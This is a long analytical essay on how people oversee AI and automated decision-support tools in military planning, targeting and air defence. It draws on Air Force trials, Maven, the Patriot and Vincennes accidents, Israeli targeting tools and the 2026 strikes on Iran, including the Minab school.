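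Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems involving several services, allowed an hour to solve them and put the operators under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages long, but the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

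The result still has some relevance to a real war, where staffs will also face unfamiliar problems and a tool that stores every missile range in the briefing could help them. But it may not apply to routine planning by experienced staff, or to a headquarters whose data nobody has cleaned up. The organisers also introduced weather by hand, for example by closing an airfield, because the simulation could not fully include it. The round was therefore a weak test of whether the tools still made errors like the infrared one.

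Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) and warned that language models may not know military jargon. Henley does not say which tools used language models, so the 97% figure cannot be treated as a result for language models in staff planning.

The same release says that trust in the tools rose steadily during the trial, but its only evidence is participants' comments. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to regard some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Her attitude sounds sensible, but the Air Force has also given no figure for how often the crews found and repaired the remaining 20%, so it is unclear whether her trust was well calibrated.

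### The 2026 trials

In MASH, users had a more explicit role in checking the software. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that airmen and members of the Space Force acted as "expert evaluators", who tested the software's reasoning for weaknesses and told the developers sitting behind them what they found. MASH came closer than the earlier rounds to testing whether users can spot errors, but Henley does not report how many they found or missed.

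Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had spent that week adapting the tools to its comments, two advantages that a unit receiving finished software will not have.

In a further DASH round, a member of the Space Force led a crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says that participants could immediately see measurements from runs with and without the tools, but gives no results for speed or validity. Immediate feedback could help users learn when a tool is reliable if it shows them which recommendations were wrong as well as how quickly the crew worked. Ohlund wants future trials to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more realistic but harder to score, because evaluators could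 disagree about whether a user was right to reject a plan.

### Why more options may not mean better decisions

Suppose a crew writes three plans, each with a 48% chance of being workable, and a tool writes ten, each with a 70% chance. If the chances are independent, the crew will produce at least one workable plan 86% of the time, and the tool almost always will. A commander who can recognise a workable plan therefore gains a lot from the extra options. A commander who picks at random gets a workable plan 48% of the time from the crew and 70% from the tool, however many plans the tool offers.

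It is also generous to assume that the plans fail independently. If all ten depend on the same infrared weapon and cloud covers the target, they all fail. Checking all ten at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the 16 minutes Claude gave for people to write three plans themselves.

Careless checking can also do harm. Based on the figures from the coalition round, a user who replaced a random one in ten of the best tool's plans with human plans would cut the share of valid plans from 97% to about 92%. A valid plan may still be worse than an alternative if it puts more aircraft or civilians at risk.

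The organisers reply that people kept the final say. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the 2025 trials, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the human will always be the final decision-maker. Claude likewise said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check whether plans were viable. Ohlund also argues that having many options lets a commander keep alternatives open as the situation changes.

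This is a reasonable answer to the fear that software will act alone. But Claude's version depends on users being able to find the faults, and no evidence from the trials has been published on how well they do this. The final say may also mean less as the software does more of the work. Ohlund describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". In the MASH release, Ohlund notes that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. The person with the final say may then see only a short list, with little sign of what the software or the battle manager left out.

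None of the DASH or MASH releases reports how often users caught a wrong recommendation. Organisers could measure this without much difficulty by planting errors, as in the test suggested for explanation features, and could also count how many good recommendations the crews rejected. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second round, so it may already have some of this information.

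### Soldiers and engineers in the 18th Airborne Corps

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, has worked with Maven for much longer than the two weeks of a DASH round. According to the U.S. Department of War, the corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now take place three times a year. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of this work. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

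In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practise finding and identifying targets, excluding those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They start with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps tied these exercises to a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, so developers soon learned whether a change had worked. At least 21 companies took part, and managers sometimes gave several of them the same task to compare their approaches.

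Engineers from the companies worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted which features helped or annoyed them. Some deployed abroad with the corps. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better and helped the developers improve it for different conditions.

At first many soldiers doubted that AI was any use to artillery, and one told the researchers that it didn't work. Much of this doubt faded with experience. Later, operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, which Probasco suggests could count as justified scepticism. This is the nearest thing to calibrated trust in the public record of exercises, because their reliance on the software changed with its performance.

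Probasco describes occasions when soldiers noticed that accuracy had fallen, but does not report how often it fell without anyone noticing, or whether the soldiers did better with the algorithms off. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who turned off an AI assistant, convinced that it would be dangerous, but does not say whether the pilot was right. Soldiers may also find it easier to notice that a detector is failing when it draws boxes round dozens of snowdrifts than to catch one plausible error when it is otherwise working well.

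The corps had unusual advantages. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an experienced artillery officer who also understood AI's limits and military contracting, led the work. Soldiers without technical training could describe a fault in their own words to a nearby engineer, who could work out the cause. Probasco studied the case as a success and relied mainly on people involved, so the account is better evidence that this arrangement can work than of how often it does.

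### Twenty people and two thousand

In the best-known claim about Scarlet Dragon, Probasco writes that the corps, using Maven and a cell of roughly 20 people, showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell, reputed to be the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The report gives no figures for the performance that the corps matched, such as targets per hour, time per target or the share of correct identifications. Some of these may be secret, since Probasco considered details of the system's use unsuitable for publication. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the two cells did equally good work or only worked equally fast.

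It is also unclear who the 2,000 were. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report from the air commander's headquarters, lists 1,966 people in the entire Combined Air Operations Center on 21 March 2003. The centre ran the whole air campaign, which involved 41,404 sorties in 30 days. In that time, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets, a total of slightly more than one mission an hour.

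The claim's "more than two thousand" is close to 1,966, so it may count the whole centre, although neither source makes the connection. If so, the claim compares a small targeting cell with an organisation that was also scheduling tankers, managing airspace and planning the next day's strikes. The corps' 20 people also had outside help from engineers and satellite operators. A fair comparison would count supporting staff on both sides or on neither.

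The conditions also differed: the Iraq staff directed real aircraft against an enemy who fired back and moved among civilians, whereas Scarlet Dragon used simulations and practice targets. Maven may well have saved a lot of labour by putting satellite images, approvals and weapon assignments into one system. But even a well-founded ratio would not show that the smaller cell caught as many mistakes, and with fewer people there may be fewer chances to notice one.

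This is more pressing because Army leaders next want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Twenty people working on separate targets would have 72 seconds for each one, or 36 seconds if every target needed two people to look at it.

Later accounts have made the claim firmer or changed it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* said that the Iraq cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers, which removes the ambiguity in "benefitted from". In 2026 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quoted the original passage and called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but added no data. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing *The Economist*, O'Callaghan, a retired colonel, has since made the more modest claim that Maven let staff plan an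 operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. That figure comes from a classified study and concerns planning a whole operation rather than running a targeting cell, so it does not confirm the ratio of 100 to one.

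## Accidents with automated air defence

Air-defence accidents show how users handle a system's mistakes more clearly than the Air Force's trials do, because investigators can compare what the system recorded with what a trained crew believed and did. The two best-documented cases are American. In 2003 the Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, and in 1988 a Navy cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, also covers the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but much less is public about what those crews saw on their screens.

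### Patriot before 2003

Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them by flight path and other features. The crew sees each classification as an icon. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot operates much lower, where the airspace is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and the Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Stories of near misses with friendly aircraft circulated afterwards, but the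 Army came home very confident in the system.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. An earlier review, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that crews did not learn about it in training, so they could go on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

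### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which established this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world.
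2. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
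4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

The crew had little information to check the icon against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that they would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly if they had understood that picture better. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and their training had covered generic threats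 but not how to spot false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of one minute seems more reliable, since the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though Hawley may be timing a shorter stage of the process. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the accident. This seems too strong, because the inquiry listed several other contributory factors and found that a working IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

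The crew also needed to know how rare real missiles were. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Board warned that even very unlikely failures could kill friendly aircrew in such conditions. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile warning, crews would have seen about four false warnings and nine real ones, making nearly a third of the warnings false. Hawley counted 11 American Patriot engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

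### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, units put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired, but they left the software in automatic mode. Then interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

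False tracks happened more than once. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a report connected with the television programme *60 Minutes*, the journalist Robert Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battery, recalls operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles.

The standby order added a human check, but the person making the check either did not know or did not remember what the software would do next. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

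### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, recorded its data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's testimony.

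| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending a type of IFF code that any aircraft can send | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; the same code and no other | An operator reported a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching; another called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
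| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, still climbing | At about this range, reports began that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing | Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key |

The first label followed fleet instructions for every aircraft coming from Iran. The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had selected the Airbus on one display, but the IFF equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport until someone changed its setting by hand. Nobody did so for almost 90 seconds, and during that time a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

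The crew's belief that a climbing aircraft was diving is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent had the correct altitude on the console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is coming distort the data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought that the petty officer might have read out the falling range and that others mistook it for altitude. Three other crew members supported the report, but perhaps not independently. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the Airbus passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

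Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of it on the gunboats. Rogers first planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so Rogers relied on an experienced air-warfare officer in the next seat. That officer had the correct altitude on a console but passed on the petty officer's reports, later saying, "I had no reason to doubt them." To put this officer in that seat, Rogers had left the ship's own air-defence post to a less experienced officer, which removed a second check. The aircraft also did not answer repeated radio warnings, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

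Another ship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was a civilian flight, and the captain decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to the Sides. That decision was easier than the one on the Vincennes, but it shows that people could read the data correctly at the time.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still attack. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. Their caution seems right, because the crew had already believed for several minutes that the aircraft was an F-14.

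Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The official record supports only part of the account in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which says that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Aegis accurately recorded the climb and the IFF code, both of which were consistent with an airliner. But Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was left to human judgement. The crew themselves entered the labels "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14", so the large screen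 then showed their mistake among accurate radar data.

Kahn and colleagues also present the case as one in which a bias against automation caused harm, but Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew overlooked or misread Aegis's altitude figures and put too much faith in one IFF reading. Algorithm aversion is therefore the wrong name for what happened, and the accident provides little evidence of how people respond to advice they distrust.

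### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the Army and the Navy is more useful. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things, from helping a person identify a track to firing without human action, but the two services chose to use them very differently. The table adds details from Hawley and the official investigation.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
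|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors helped identify tracks even in autonomous modes |
| Staffing | Two people in a van controlled a battery's fire | Several qualified sailors worked in a control room |
| Training | Drills, with an emphasis on trusting the system | Warnings that equipment fails, and that sailors are responsible |
| Changes made or proposed after the accidents | New software, a larger control team at battalion level, training in judgement | Clearer displays, psychological testing of operators, a stronger air-defence post |

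Part of the evidence for the Navy's approach is a training manual from 1991, three years after the accident, so it may not describe what the Vincennes crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors must also assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they do not receive the correct IFF reply. A crew that is sceptical of its equipment can therefore still reach the most dangerous conclusion. The comparison also does not show which approach is safer, because there were very few accidents, they were 15 years apart, and Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion.

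The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, and the Army tried out a battalion control team similar to the one on Aegis ships. The Vincennes had an Aegis team of this kind when its accident happened. Adding people to a team can bring in more information, but they can also repeat one colleague's error.

Hawley watched a unit prepare for a 2006 test of the new software and the larger team. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more skill than Army training provided. Hawley saw better training methods on the way, but by 2017 had become less optimistic about using such systems safely.

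In the Navy's case, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised modified displays and psychological testing. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. These changes addressed specific causes of the accident and did not include telling crews to trust Aegis more or less.

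Some writers blame the people who buy and build the systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootings to argue that faulty acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise calls brittleness and opacity design problems, not operator problems. The missing altitude display, the IFF setting that did not follow the selected aircraft, and Patriot's broad criteria are good evidence for this view. But training also mattered. Testers knew that Patriot misclassified tracks, and the Army could have told its crews this without changing any software.

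### Two different mistakes

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias by accepting a wrong classification, but nobody had told them how accurate the system was. They would have benefited from a description of the known error, a reminder that nearly everything in the sky was friendly, and a second source of information.

The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data from Aegis, so a warning to be suspicious of the system would not have helped them and might have made them even less likely to check its altitude figures. They needed the altitude displayed where the captain could see it, and someone assigned to compare spoken reports with the console. Teaching users only "do not trust the machine too much" therefore prepares them for an accident like the Tornado's but not for one like that of the Vincennes.

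The F/A-18 accident fits neither description, because the tactical director had not yet decided to fire and misunderstood which action would make the software fire.

### How far present AI tools resemble air defence

Patriot and Aegis apply rules that engineers wrote. After the Tornado accident, investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad and recommend basing them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Army could also have warned in the manual that an aircraft that descends towards the battery and does not answer IFF may appear as an anti-radiation missile. Developers cannot write a complete list of such warnings for a detector that has learned from images. They can report that it misses launchers under trees if they have tested it there, but they cannot easily tell which untested scenes will cause errors. A language model is even harder to describe, because a small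 change in the question can produce a different error.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. It took operational tests to show how Patriot's rules failed in practice, and a list of those rules would not have included the interference that caused the false missile track. With both kinds of system, armed forces discover many errors only by testing in realistic conditions. Users also have trouble with the errors that remain. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers who test teams of people and AI, including in health care, report that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from AI mistakes.

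A larger difference is how much time people have to decide. The Patriot crew thought that waiting could kill them, whereas staff considering a building as a target can often wait for another image. Users of planning and targeting tools are therefore probably less ready to accept a recommendation than air defence crews are. This difference shrinks if commanders expect the staff to judge hundreds of targets an hour.

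Mistakes in air defence also come to light quickly, because an aircraft goes missing. The Navy learned the same day that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. But if software wrongly labels a house as a command post and a strike destroys it, the staff may never learn of the mistake, and so may keep trusting the tool.

In the Vincennes case, Rogers acted on a petty officer's mistaken spoken summary while the correct number was on a console nearby. A commander who reads a language model's summary of a target file is in a similar position if the summary is wrong and the underlying reports are right. The commander would have to check those reports to discover the error.

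## Evidence from recent wars

After the Vincennes accident, investigators could play back the ship's tapes. Armed forces seem to have released no comparable records of AI decision-support tools in the wars since 2023, so outsiders don't know what users saw on their screens, how long they looked or how often they refused a recommendation. The evidence comes from soldiers who spoke to journalists, officials describing their own programmes, and people who investigate strikes from outside.

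Soldiers can describe how they worked but may not know whether their experience was typical. Officials, who have the totals, also have an interest in making the tools look good. Outside investigators can often establish what a missile hit, but they seldom learn what the person who approved the strike had read. Each claim below is graded strong if physical evidence or independent investigations support it, moderate if several insiders agree on it, and weak if it comes from one interested party that offers no data.

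### Twenty seconds with Lavender

In the best-known account of wartime users, published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described the AI tool Lavender to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. At one point Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In earlier wars, the officers said, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target before a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders pressed for more targets and the process became much faster.

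One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man.

This officer knew that the review involved almost no real checking, and does not sound like someone the machine had fooled. Another said that in wartime it was not worth spending staff time on a junior militant, so staff accepted the software's margin of error. The testimony is compatible with the experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts, because an officer can distrust a tool and still approve its targets if superiors want them quickly.

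The number of targets per officer does not explain why each review lasted only 20 seconds. Sixty targets take 20 minutes at that pace, and at five minutes each they would take five hours, which still fits into one shift. The officer may have had other duties, or may have feared losing track of the targets.

The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others were based on a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In the official process, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers also revise proposed targets in a "target room", and only a commander can order a strike.

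Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts may be partly true. The 20-second check may have been one of several reviews, though later reviews would have added little protection if nobody looked at new evidence. The testimony is moderate evidence that some officers approved targets this way early in the war, but weak evidence of how common the practice was, because the six officers were anonymous and chose to talk.

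### The error rate commanders accepted

The officers also said their superiors had approved Lavender for general use in recommending targets before individual names came up for review. Staff had first checked a sample of its list and found it 90% accurate. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 men, about 3,700 entries were wrong.

An army that attacks everyone on such a list makes nine correct strikes for each wrongful one. Even without counting harm to relatives and neighbours, this is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike does less than nine times as much harm as a correct strike does good, and a junior officer at a screen can't settle whether that is true.

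The 90% figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant and which names they sampled. Adding names to such a list to meet demand will probably make it less accurate, because the clearest cases tend to be added first.

Other rules increased the harm from each strike. The officers said that men linked to Hamas's military wing became potential targets whatever their rank. The military preferred to attack junior members at home, where they were easier to find, and typically used unguided bombs because it did not want to use scarce, expensive guided bombs on them. Later reporting emphasized such rules more than the software. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. An officer following that order could kill 20 bystanders while attacking a correctly identified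 militant, without relying too much on any tool.

Commanders could have had each name checked more thoroughly by using more staff or starting more slowly. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working ten hours a day could finish in 25 days. These figures are only an illustration, and a proper investigation of one man might take days, but the military's targeting division had hundreds of people.

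### What happened to the Gospel's rejected targets

Outsiders know less about how users treated the Gospel, the tool that proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targeting division produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, up from 50 a year in Gaza, and that forces attacked half of the new targets. At that rate, an 11-day war would have yielded 1,100 targets and 550 attacks. But according to other reports, the Gospel produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. Kohavi was probably counting the whole division's work, so his figure is a poor measure of what the software added.

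Users may have rejected the other half of the targets, but it is equally possible that the air force had better uses for its aircraft or that the war ended first.

A proper record of rejections would also have helped the developers. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found in its review of the 2021 war that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and ruled out. So when an analyst correctly decided that a suspicious building was harmless, the model could not learn from that decision. The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

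Israeli targeting tools sometimes showed users very little detail. A senior military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. An officer who sees green needs to know whether it means that the building is empty or that it holds a number of civilians someone else has judged acceptable.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

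The Pentagon reported 13,000 targets in 38 days for the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or about 342 a day. If one person spent 20 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews would take 114 hours of work a day. The 20 minutes is hypothetical, since the Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent on a target.

Some days were busier than the average. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, quotes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made in June 2026 for a lawsuit over Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said that the government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or 500 targets a day. The table shows how many reviewers would be needed at each pace if they worked 12-hour shifts without a break.

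| Time per target | Hours of review at 342 a day | Reviewers | Hours of review at 500 a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 28.5 | 3 | 41.7 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 114 | 10 | 167 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 342 | 29 | 500 | 42 |

Ten or even 42 reviewers is not many for a headquarters running a war, so the pace does not prove that the reviews were hasty. Time is shorter for the commanders who approve the targets. A single commander who approved 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each, or less than a minute and a half at 500 targets a day. Commanders can delegate or approve a whole list at once, but then they depend on whoever checked the entries.

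Planned targets need not compete for time in this way. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine to the defence secretary refers to "preselected lists" for the first strikes (Kaine, 2026). Staff can check such lists before a war, but the checks may be out of date by the time it starts.

Targets that appear during the fighting leave less time for checking. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how commanders can use Maven, combined with a language model, to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce new lists, all within minutes. Staff who have just finished one list may already have another waiting, and checking targets may become the slowest part of the process. If commanders judge staff by how many targets are waiting, staff will have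 a reason to check less.

Brad Cooper, the admiral in charge of the campaign, has confirmed that it used AI tools. But the strike totals are weak evidence of how users behaved, because officials published them to show what the tools can do and did not include refusals. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that even the politicians who oversee the armed forces had little more information.

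### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures. The strike is the best-documented targeting error of the war, though there is much less evidence about its cause than about the strike itself.

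The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) cites sources who said that the military's own first damage assessments pointed to the United States within a week. *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council reached the same conclusion in September. They found that the school building "was the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The experts saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility.

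If the weapons hit the building the planners had chosen, the planners must have misidentified it or failed to check it. The evidence for this explanation is moderate, because several insiders support it. CNN's sources said the military believed, based at least partly on outdated intelligence, that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Kaine's letter cites public reports that an analyst had questioned the assessment as early as 2019. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances to the complex by early 2016, and that a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. A user with no technical training could have seen the play area in a recent picture.

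CNN also reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

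If these sources are right, the platform displayed a correct warning and the commanders overrode it. Anyone who counted overrides as a sign of human judgement would have counted this one too. The warning may have been hard to act on, because a warning that appears on a large share of entries does not show which one is a school. Even so, a quick check of each entry might have been feasible. If 1,000 entries carried the warning and each check took 20 minutes, 28 analysts could finish in one 12-hour shift. Replacing old intelligence would often take longer, but a play area beside a supposed naval base should at least have led someone to question the entry.

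It remains unclear whether an AI tool played any part. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign, but the Pentagon had not released them as of mid-September.

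An AI tool could have contributed without making the original mistake. If an old database entry lists a site as a naval base, software that ranks naval bases will include it, and the ranked list may look more current than the entry behind it. Planners may instead have taken the target from an older list without using AI. Or perhaps nobody ran a tool that could have detected the change by comparing new images with old ones. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, so the missing findings are needed to choose a remedy as well as to assign blame.

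The military has also been slow to learn from the case. CNN's sources said that, as of early July, it had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. They also said Central Command let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, although it was still launching strikes and could have used the information to avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Either way, staff choosing new targets apparently went months without a full account of what had gone wrong in this case.

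### What witnesses told Congress

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, the day before the UN experts published their findings, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was probably the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives.

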